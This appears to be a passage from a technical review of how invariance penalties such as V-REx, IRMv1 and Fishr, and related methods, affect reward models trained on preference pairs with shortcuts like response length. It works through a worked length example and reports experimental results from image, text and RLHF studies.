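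IGA's advantage also requires trainable features. If the features are frozen and the model uses only length, the mean gradients on A and B differ by 0.1 at every length weight, so IGA cannot reduce the difference by changing that weight.

When all scores are equal, the squared gradient on a preference pair depends on the feature difference but not on which response won. If feature differences are equally large in every source, the uncentred form of Fishr therefore has no quartic term, and its pressure on a weak shortcut fades even faster than V-REx's.

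### V-REx on preference pairs

The formula for the remaining weight assumes squared error. For logistic loss, Wang and colleagues show that the objective has the same form near zero, but the formula is then only an approximation for small weights. They also warn that a penalty built from risks or gradients has to be expanded again with the new loss. For V-REx on pairs this is short. With d for the difference in the feature between the two responses, the source risk is

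R_e = log 2 − a_e·b + (E_e[d²]/8)·b² − …, where a_e = E_e[(y − ½)·d].

In general, the V-REx penalty has a term quadratic in w and θ that is proportional to the covariance between a_e and the source's risk at b = 0. A constant reward has a risk of log 2 on every source, so this term vanishes and the leading term is Var(a_e)·b², which is quartic in w and θ. For length, a_e is 0.4 on A and 0.3 on B, so the penalty is 0.0025b², the same as the exact value for the length-only model. The extension to logistic loss therefore supports the prediction that V-REx shrinks a shortcut without removing it.

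Solving the length example exactly, with both features available, confirms this:

| β | Length weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 |

The quality weight is 1.10 throughout. The length weight, once it is small, is close to 1.4/(1 + 0.0075β), the same form as for a quartic penalty. Above β ≈ 47, length weighs less than quality, and the model ranks every pair by quality. In this example, weakening the shortcut is enough to correct the rankings, although longer responses still earn slightly more reward.

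However, a useful reward model has already learned something about quality, so the argument should compare the sources' risks under a model that uses only quality, and these can differ. Suppose harder comparisons add a fixed 0.05 to that model's risk on B. With the quality weight held at 1.10, the risks are equal at a length weight of −0.66, so a strong V-REx penalty makes the model prefer short responses. If the extra 0.05 falls on A instead, the penalty moves the length weight towards +0.66. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their prediction for V-REx to sources with equal risk at zero shortcut weight.

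### Tests on small networks and MNIST

Wang and colleagues first tested their predictions on artificial data with one stable feature, one shortcut and several noise features. Networks with one to three hidden layers broadly showed the predicted patterns, but at penalty weights that varied with the network. In the two-parameter model, penalties damaged the stable feature sooner with 256 examples per source than with 8,192, because chance differences between small samples make a stable feature look unstable.

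Their MNIST experiment is closer to reward modelling, since it uses logistic loss and the network has to learn its features from images. The network predicts whether a digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The shortcut is a bright marker in the corner. Its correlation with the label averages 0.70 over four training sources and is −0.70 in the test sources.

In one version, every source contains the same images with the same flipped labels, so only the markers differ. In the other, each source has its own images, matched as closely as possible. The table gives the marker's effect on the output relative to ordinary training, and two AUC scores. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The digit score uses the correct labels and averages out the marker. The test score uses the noisy labels,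 which limit it to about 0.75.

| Images | Method and λ | Marker effect | Digit AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Ordinary training | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Shared | V-REx, 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Shared | Fishr, 30 million | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Separate | Ordinary training | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Separate | V-REx, 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Separate | Fishr, 1 million | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
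| Separate | Fishr, 10 million | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

With shared images, V-REx and Fishr cut the marker's effect by more than 99% and preserved almost all of the network's ability to recognise digits. A quartic penalty can therefore come close enough to removing a shortcut for practical purposes. Both penalties did much worse with separate images. Raising Fishr's λ tenfold removed most of the remaining marker effect, but it also reduced the network's ability to recognise digits, and test performance did not improve. Wang and colleagues point out that even a small remaining shortcut can change the rankings if the penalty has also shrunk the differences due to the stable feature.

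Preference datasets resemble the second version because they contain different prompts and responses. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that difference, because each source in the second version also has only a quarter as many images.

### Why a strong penalty can erase quality too

A constant reward has zero penalty under both V-REx and IRMv1. When no informative model has equal risks across sources, as with label noise that differs between them, a large enough penalty weight β therefore makes the model stop using quality as well as length. *DivIL* (2025) calls the loss of useful features "over-invariance" and attributes it to too little diversity among the sources and to overly strong penalties.

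Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, describe a similar problem in training language models directly. They pair prompts whose answers a program can check, such as multiple-choice questions, with open-ended versions that a less reliable judge has to grade. A variance penalty can close the gap between the two by making the model worse at the checkable prompts. Their remedy is to treat the checkable prompts as an anchor and penalise

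Σ_e (R_e − R_anchor)²,

summed over the other contexts, with no gradient passing through R_anchor. The penalty then has no direct incentive to raise the anchor's risk.

In the length example, the remedy's effect depends on which source is the anchor. If the anchor is A, the penalty only adds weight to B, and the length weight can't fall below 1.39, the same limit as for group DRO. If the anchor is B, the weight on A can become negative, and the length weight can approach zero. So a developer would have to anchor on the source where length predicts the label less well, which may not be the one with the most reliable labels.

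IRMv1 can also trap a model near the constant reward when a better solution exists. Near zero weight, its leading term is proportional to the average of a_e², whereas the V-REx term is proportional to the variance of a_e, so IRMv1 penalises stable features as well as shortcuts. For the quality-only model, the derivative D_e is zero at weights of 0 and 1.10 but reaches −0.064 in between, so the penalty has a hump between them. If λ is above about 16, gradient descent from zero stops before the hump and never reaches 1.10, where there is no penalty and the risk is lower. At λ = 100, it stops at a weight of about 0.02, where the model gives the better response a 50.5% chance of winning.

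### When to switch the penalty on

A model that has already learned about quality starts on the far side of that hump, which is one argument for beginning with ordinary training and raising the penalty later. In an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues report that the timing of the increase was critical for both V-REx and IRMv1 on Colored MNIST. Suddenly raising the penalty weight after about 100 epochs (passes through the data) gave the best results, and an exponential schedule did significantly worse.

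Their explanation is that the network should first learn features that predict the label, and the penalty should then select the stable ones. Applying the penalty too early pushes the network towards a constant prediction before it has learned any features to select from. If the penalty comes too late, memorisation has already hidden the differences between sources.

The best time to raise the penalty was when the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on held-out data of the same kind began to grow, which can be measured without looking at the test source. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in these data, and shape 75%, so training accuracy above 85% suggests memorisation. In ordinary training, accuracy reached 85% within a few epochs and levelled off, but accuracy on grey images kept improving because the network was still learning about shape. Raising the penalty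 as soon as training accuracy levels off is therefore too early.

Krueger and colleagues call this evidence observational. They formed the hypothesis from the same Colored MNIST runs that support it, and left tests on other tasks to later work. The MNIST experiments by Wang and colleagues don't settle the question, because the penalty was constant from the first step. A later start might have preserved more of the digit features.

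For a reward model, the same check would compare training and held-out accuracy separately for each source. The model memorises a small source first if training repeats it many times, so the right moment for a large source may be too late for a small one. In a single pass over the data, each new batch contains pairs the model hasn't trained on, so memorising individual pairs can't hide a gap in risk.

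On Colored MNIST, memorisation eventually drove both the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the risks close to zero. Raising the penalty weight at that point multiplies a value that is already near zero.

### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

The result by Yoshida and Slavakis that a low training loss makes the IRMv1 penalty small comes with an explicit bound. If the training risks sum to at most δ, and the derivative of each risk with respect to the output scale changes at a rate of at most L, then

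D_e² ≤ 2Lδ on every training source.

For the pairwise loss, L can be as large as a quarter of the mean squared margin, which grows as the model becomes more confident, so the bound is loose. For two sources where every chosen response scores 5 more than the rejected one, the bound on D_e² is 0.17, while the true value is 0.001.

They argue that the problem is worst when the sources are similar and the network has many more parameters than it needs, because a shortcut can then produce a low loss on every source. Their solution is to extrapolate the penalty between sources, as MM-REx does with risks. This requires a penalty that is linear in the data distribution, and the square of an average isn't. They therefore square the derivative for each example before averaging:

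J_e = E_e[(derivative of the loss on one example)²].

J_e is always at least D_e². The mm-IRMv1 method replaces the risks in the MM-REx formula with the J_e values, and v-IRMv1 uses the sum of these values plus a multiple of their variance.

On a linear task with two sources, both methods usually came closer to the causal weights than IRMv1, and mm-IRMv1 did best. With source noise levels of 0.2 and 1, mm-IRMv1 cut the mean squared error of the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22. With levels of 0.2 and 0.6, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01, so extrapolation did not make up for sources that were too similar.

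They also trained a ResNet-18 network with 11.7 million parameters on image data. These are some of the test accuracies:

| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 76.7% | 48.4% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 75.5% | 68.2% |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% | 75.9% | 69.3% |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8% | 72.7% | 68.0% |

Over the last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST, ordinary IRMv1 had a penalty close to zero but lower test accuracy than the new methods, whose penalties stayed higher. With a small network of 0.3 million parameters, mm-IRMv1 did better than v-IRMv1 (67.0% against 65.9%). With the larger network, v-IRMv1 did better, which Yoshida and Slavakis attribute to abrupt changes in which source has the largest penalty. The gains on Colored MNIST are probably overstated, because they chose the settings using validation data from the test source.

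The new penalty can also shrink a correct weight when preference labels are noisy. For a pair, the squared derivative is (σ(Δ) − y)²Δ², which is positive even when the model's probability is exactly right. The quality-only model with a weight of 1.10 has D_e = 0 on both sources of the length example, but J_e = 0.23. At λ = 1, the penalty lowers this model's best weight from 1.10 to 0.39, although the sources agree completely about quality.

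## How have the three penalties fared in experiments, and what has been tried on preference data?

The main comparisons of the three penalties come from image classification, apart from the linear experiment with unequal noise and the MNIST tests by Wang and colleagues. Most of the image classification comparisons date from 2019 to 2022, when Colored MNIST was the usual first test.

### Colored MNIST

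The network has to predict whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Going by shape alone would score 75%. Going by colour alone would score 85% on the two training sources together, but only 10% on the test source.

Ramé and colleagues compared the methods on the same small network, using settings from a grid search for IRM. The penalty weight stayed low for 190 epochs and then jumped to a large value. These are averages over ten runs, and the last column uses test images without colour:

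| Method | Training | Test | Grey test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |

Ordinary training gives the highest accuracy on grey images. Even without a penalty, the network learns to recognise shapes, but colour overrides shape in its test predictions. The penalties mainly reduce the effect of colour on the output. They also make shape recognition worse, by about 5 points with IRM and less than 1 point with Fishr.

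The task suits the penalties unusually well because it has a single shortcut and the gap between the sources is large compared with the sampling error. The flip rate is also 25% in every source, so the noise floors are equal, as V-REx requires.

Krueger and colleagues also tested versions in which the training sources differed in their mix of classes, digits or colours. With suitable settings, V-REx worked under larger differences of this kind than IRM did. Depending on the degree of imbalance, either V-REx or IRM worked with more of the settings they tried.

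### DomainBed and the choice of validation data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in 2021 to compare such methods under common rules. It has seven image datasets, including its own version of Colored MNIST. Each method gets 20 random hyperparameter settings and the same number of training steps, and each source is the test source in turn. The experimenter picks the best setting using validation images from either the test source or the training sources.

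Ramé and colleagues report both. CORAL, in the table below, makes the covariance of the network's features match across sources:

| Method | Colored MNIST, tuned on test source | Colored MNIST, tuned on training sources | All seven, tuned on test source | All seven, tuned on training sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.8% | 51.5% | 68.7% | 66.6% |
| Group DRO | 61.1% | 52.1% | 67.9% | 64.8% |
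| IRM | 67.7% | 52.0% | 66.9% | 65.4% |
| V-REx | 67.0% | 51.8% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Fishr | 68.8% | 52.0% | 70.8% | 67.1% |
| CORAL | 58.6% | 51.5% | 69.2% | 67.5% |

The Colored MNIST columns average over three test sources, two of which have the usual link between colour and label. On the reversed source alone, V-REx scored 55.2% and Fishr 58.9% when tuned on that source. When tuned on the training sources, they scored 10.2% and 10.1%, no better than a network that uses only colour.

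The same thing would happen in the length example, where a reward model that ranks by length is right on 85% of held-out pairs from A and B, and one that ranks by quality is right on 75%. Choosing β by held-out accuracy would therefore rule out every β large enough to make quality outweigh length, and choosing it by held-out loss would give β = 0.

Ramé and colleagues prefer tuning on the test source, arguing that anyone deploying a model would first label some examples to check it. Their argument is plausible for reward models. On source C, where length is uninformative, the two models score 50% and 75%, a gap of almost four standard errors with a hundred labelled pairs. But a developer who has such pairs can also train on them or use them to weight the other data, which weakens the case for a method designed to work without them.

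They also suggest choosing models by calibration on the training sources. This would work in the length example, where the pooled model is miscalibrated on both sources. It would fail if the sources had flip rates of 10% and 35%, because no informative model would be calibrated on both.

The penalties do much less on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, even when tuned on the test source. Ordinary training averages 70.5%, Fishr 71.1%, V-REx 68.4% and IRM 66.7%. Nearly all of the gap between V-REx and ordinary training comes from DomainNet, which has six sources and 345 classes. V-REx scored 30.1% there and ordinary training 41.3%. On the other five datasets, the two differ by about 0.2 points on average.

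Ramé and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difference between sources. In Colored MNIST, the link between a feature and the label changes, while in the other datasets mostly the inputs change, for example from photographs to sketches. Preference datasets differ in both ways, since they cover different topics and the longer response wins more often in some than in others.

Some of the differences between methods come from implementation. The V-REx result in the table doesn't use the moving average that Fishr uses. With the moving average, V-REx averages 68.6% on Colored MNIST, almost the same as Fishr's 68.8%. IGA, which matches mean gradients, rose from 29.2% to 50.0% on the reversed source when Ramé and colleagues restricted it to the last layer and added a warm-up period and a moving average. Combining IGA with Fishr gave 66.3%, better than either alone.

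### IRM on text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on text by training a linear layer on a frozen encoder, as a developer might train a reward head. But their model labels one text at a time instead of comparing two.

They built shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted a marker word that agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one training source and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the marker. In the third, they selected texts so that an existing feature lined up with the label in 70% and 90% of cases. The test set reversed each shortcut completely. The table gives test accuracy with ordinary training and then with IRM:

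| Shortcut | Helpful book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker follows the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selected texts | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM improved test accuracy in all nine cases, and lowered accuracy on held-out texts from the training sources by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

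Grunenwald and colleagues then varied the difference between the sources. When the sources did not differ, IRM did no better than ordinary training. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and its test accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. Each source had at least 35,000 texts, so a small difference was much easier to detect than it would be in a preference dataset of 1,000 pairs.

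IRM also remained robust as label noise increased, while ordinary training relied more and more on the shortcut. But both sources had the same flip rate, so this doesn't test the case where IRMv1 shrinks the reward scale because one source is noisier.

Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. In the first, the model had to use short biographies to tell a male-typical profession from a female-typical one. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of biographies from one training source, 80% from the other, and none in the test set. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. It helped most when the two professions were similar, but on the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, it reached only 47.1%, which is below chance.

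The other experiment put Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. The table gives accuracy on reviews with no added name, with a name that fits the sentiment, and with a name that contradicts it:

| Method | No added name | Name fits | Name misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

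At λ = 100 the names had much less effect, but accuracy averaged over the test conditions fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. At λ = 10 average accuracy rose slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but the names kept most of their influence. There could be a similar trade-off for length.

In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues constructed the sources so that the shortcut varied. Earlier studies that they review had less success with naturally occurring sources. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) found little benefit from IRM when they used the genres of a language-inference dataset as sources, and more when they built sources that differed in a known bias. The WILDS benchmark (2021) found no consistent advantage over ordinary training when the differences occurred naturally. A mixture of existing preference datasets is closer to the naturally occurring sources than to the constructed ones.

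### Penalties and ranking losses

There appears to be no published comparison of V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr on the Bradley–Terry loss. Recommender systems are a natural place to look for one, because many of them use the same loss under another name. *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning* (2021) gives the formula for Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR). If user u has interacted with item i but not with item j, the loss is

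−log σ(score(u, i) − score(u, j)).

The user takes the place of the prompt and the two items take the place of the responses, so the calculations for V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr still apply. The one difference is that BPR labels any item the user hasn't interacted with as the loser, even if the user has never seen it. The label noise therefore depends on which items the system has shown.

Invariant learning is an established topic in recommendation research. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) cites several methods, from 2023 onwards, for recommendation across domains and over time. *CIRR* (2025) describes a recommender with an IRM-style penalty, whose sources are time periods or groups of users with different levels of activity. It aims to learn a representation of users' preferences on which the same predictor is best in every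 source. None of this work settles how the three penalties compare on a pairwise loss.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) presents an algorithm that applies causal invariance to this problem, the first to do so as far as its authors know. The algorithm also aims for a reward that still works in new settings, but it learns from demonstrations instead of labelled comparisons.

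### Penalising the variance of returns

The closest published relative of V-REx in RLHF acts on the language model instead of the reward model. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, first trained a reward model with the ordinary pairwise loss. They then trained a language model to maximise

average return − β · (variance of the average return across groups),

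where the return is the total reward for a response.

A classifier, rather than the source dataset, determines which of two groups each response belongs to, and it is trained to make the difference in return between the groups as large as possible. Training alternates between updating the language model to reduce this difference and updating the classifier to increase it. For responses that probably belong to the low-return group, a second component relaxes the usual limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point.

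Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's preference data and on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared their responses with those of a model from standard RLHF. Each cell gives the share of wins and then of losses, and the rest were ties:

| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 40.4% / 25.9% | 29.5% / 6.7% | 34.1% / 17.7% |
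| Variance penalty only | 35.2% / 28.5% | 24.6% / 9.2% | 31.3% / 22.9% |
| Flexible limit only | 31.1% / 30.1% | 23.4% / 19.5% | 29.3% / 24.4% |

The variance penalty accounts for more of the improvement than the flexible limit does. Human judges gave similar results for the full method. The full method won more often than it lost against DPO on helpful prompts and summaries, but GPT-4 judged the two about equal on harmful prompts.

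The method also did well when Zheng and colleagues trained a model on Reddit posts and tested it on summarizing news articles. Their model lost 12.8% of the news comparisons to a model trained by reinforcement learning with no limit on how far training could change it, compared with 32.2% on Reddit.

These results are evidence that evening out returns can make RLHF more stable, but we can learn little from them about shortcuts in the reward model. If the reward model favours long responses, the returns favour them too, and equalising returns across groups doesn't correct that. The groups are also unrelated to how the preference pairs were labelled. A flexible enough classifier would separate high returns from low ones, so the penalty acts much like a penalty on the overall spread of returns. Zheng and colleagues did find that their method removed the long tail from the distribution of rewards.

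### Learning a weight for each pair

Driss, Frick and colleagues worked on the reward model itself in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They kept the ordinary pairwise loss and used a small trusted set to learn a weight for each training pair.

A reward model trained without the weights on 155,577 pairs from users of the Arena website had a loss of 0.663 on expert-labelled or automatically checked pairs about science, mathematics and coding. A constant reward has a loss of 0.693, so training on the users' preferences helped little. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557. In a separate comparison, the loss was 0.578 with learned weights and 0.619 with the best of three methods that select pairs by estimated influence.

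Driss and colleagues also combined sources of different quality. They trained on 45,000 pairs with human labels, 110,000 with labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, or both. The human pairs alone gave the lowest loss with equal weights, but the combination did best with learned weights. They also mixed human pairs with 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The flagged pairs made results worse, and learned weights reversed this in almost all cases.

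The trusted set can be small. For a fixed number of trusted pairs, using 250 to learn the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all of them. This held for every total tested. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also helped models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Unlike group DRO, weighting individual pairs can make length uninformative in sources A and B without negative weights. If pairs won by the shorter response get 5.7 times the weight of the others, the longer response's pooled share of wins falls from 85% to 50%, and quality still agrees with the label 75% of the time.

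However, length must be an unreliable predictor of preference in the trusted set. If its annotators also prefer long responses, the learned weights will preserve the shortcut. Driss and colleagues compared their method with data selection and fine-tuning, but not with invariance penalties, so we can't tell from these experiments which would work better on the same mixture.

### Starting from a known shortcut

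Several other methods for preference data start from a list of suspected shortcuts, which V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr don't need. PRISM, by Ye and colleagues, measures features such as length and vocabulary directly and has GPT-4o score others, such as sycophancy. It then trains the reward model on

−log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σ_j (correlation between the reward and feature j)².

Here Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and K is a kernel that measures how similar the two responses' shortcut features are. K is 1 when the features are the same and falls towards 0 as they differ more. Pairs with similar features therefore need a larger margin, which gives them more influence on training. But λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so the kernel changes a pair's gradient weight by at most 0.025. The correlation term probably has a larger effect.

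A correlation doesn't depend on the reward scale, so the model can't lower this penalty by shrinking its scores, as it can with V-REx. But the correlation covers responses to different prompts, and adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't affect the pairwise loss. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by lowering the scores on prompts that tend to get long responses, and still prefer the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

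Ye and colleagues trained PRISM on a mixture of eight preference datasets. It scored 87.8 on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model with the same base network and 87.0 for the next best method they list. On RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle differences in content and style, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. It also had the best average there, 71.0, but scored 46.9 on the hardest of the three levels, where another reward model scored 53.0. Ye and colleagues' list of features includes creativity and helpfulness, which are often good reasons to prefer a response, so removing their correlation with the score can remove some of the signal, as it can with length.

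Adding data is an alternative to changing the loss. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add ties: pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in a shortcut feature. Each response in a tie is equally likely to be the recorded winner, so the average loss on a tie with margin m is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0. To make a tie, they take a preferred response and change only its shortcut features.

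In the length example, a tie has no difference in quality and a length difference of +1 or −1. Adding ties to the pooled pairs gives these weights:

| Ties per 100 pairs | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 45 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The length weight approaches zero as the number of ties grows but never reaches it, because the loss on a tie is flat at m = 0. Ties don't depend on any difference between sources, so they would work even if the longer response won 85% of the time in both A and B. Unequal label noise doesn't interfere with them either, since their labels are random by design. They do require a way to change length without changing quality.

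Moya and colleagues study which ties to add. A tie's effect on training is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the model's margin between the two responses, so a tie that the model already scores equally has no effect. They prove that choosing the ties with the largest absolute margins gives the greatest expected reduction in the shortcut, to first order, among methods that use only margins. The proof relies on certain assumptions, including normally distributed feature differences. In their DPO experiments, which ranged from linear models to large language models, selected ties reduced reliance on shortcuts about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

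Another approach trains the model to represent data from different domains similarly. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury train a reward model on preference pairs from one domain while reducing the difference between that domain's distribution and that of a target domain without preference labels. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% in transfer between languages, and from 67.1% to 70.3% in transfer from clean to noisy data.

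Matching feature distributions addresses changes in the inputs more than changes in how a feature relates to the label. In the length example, responses in A and B can have the same distribution of lengths, and matching the distributions would then leave the length weight unchanged. CORAL, another method that matches feature distributions, has the same weakness. It scored 58.6% on DomainBed's Colored MNIST even when tuned on the test source, less than a percentage point above ordinary training.
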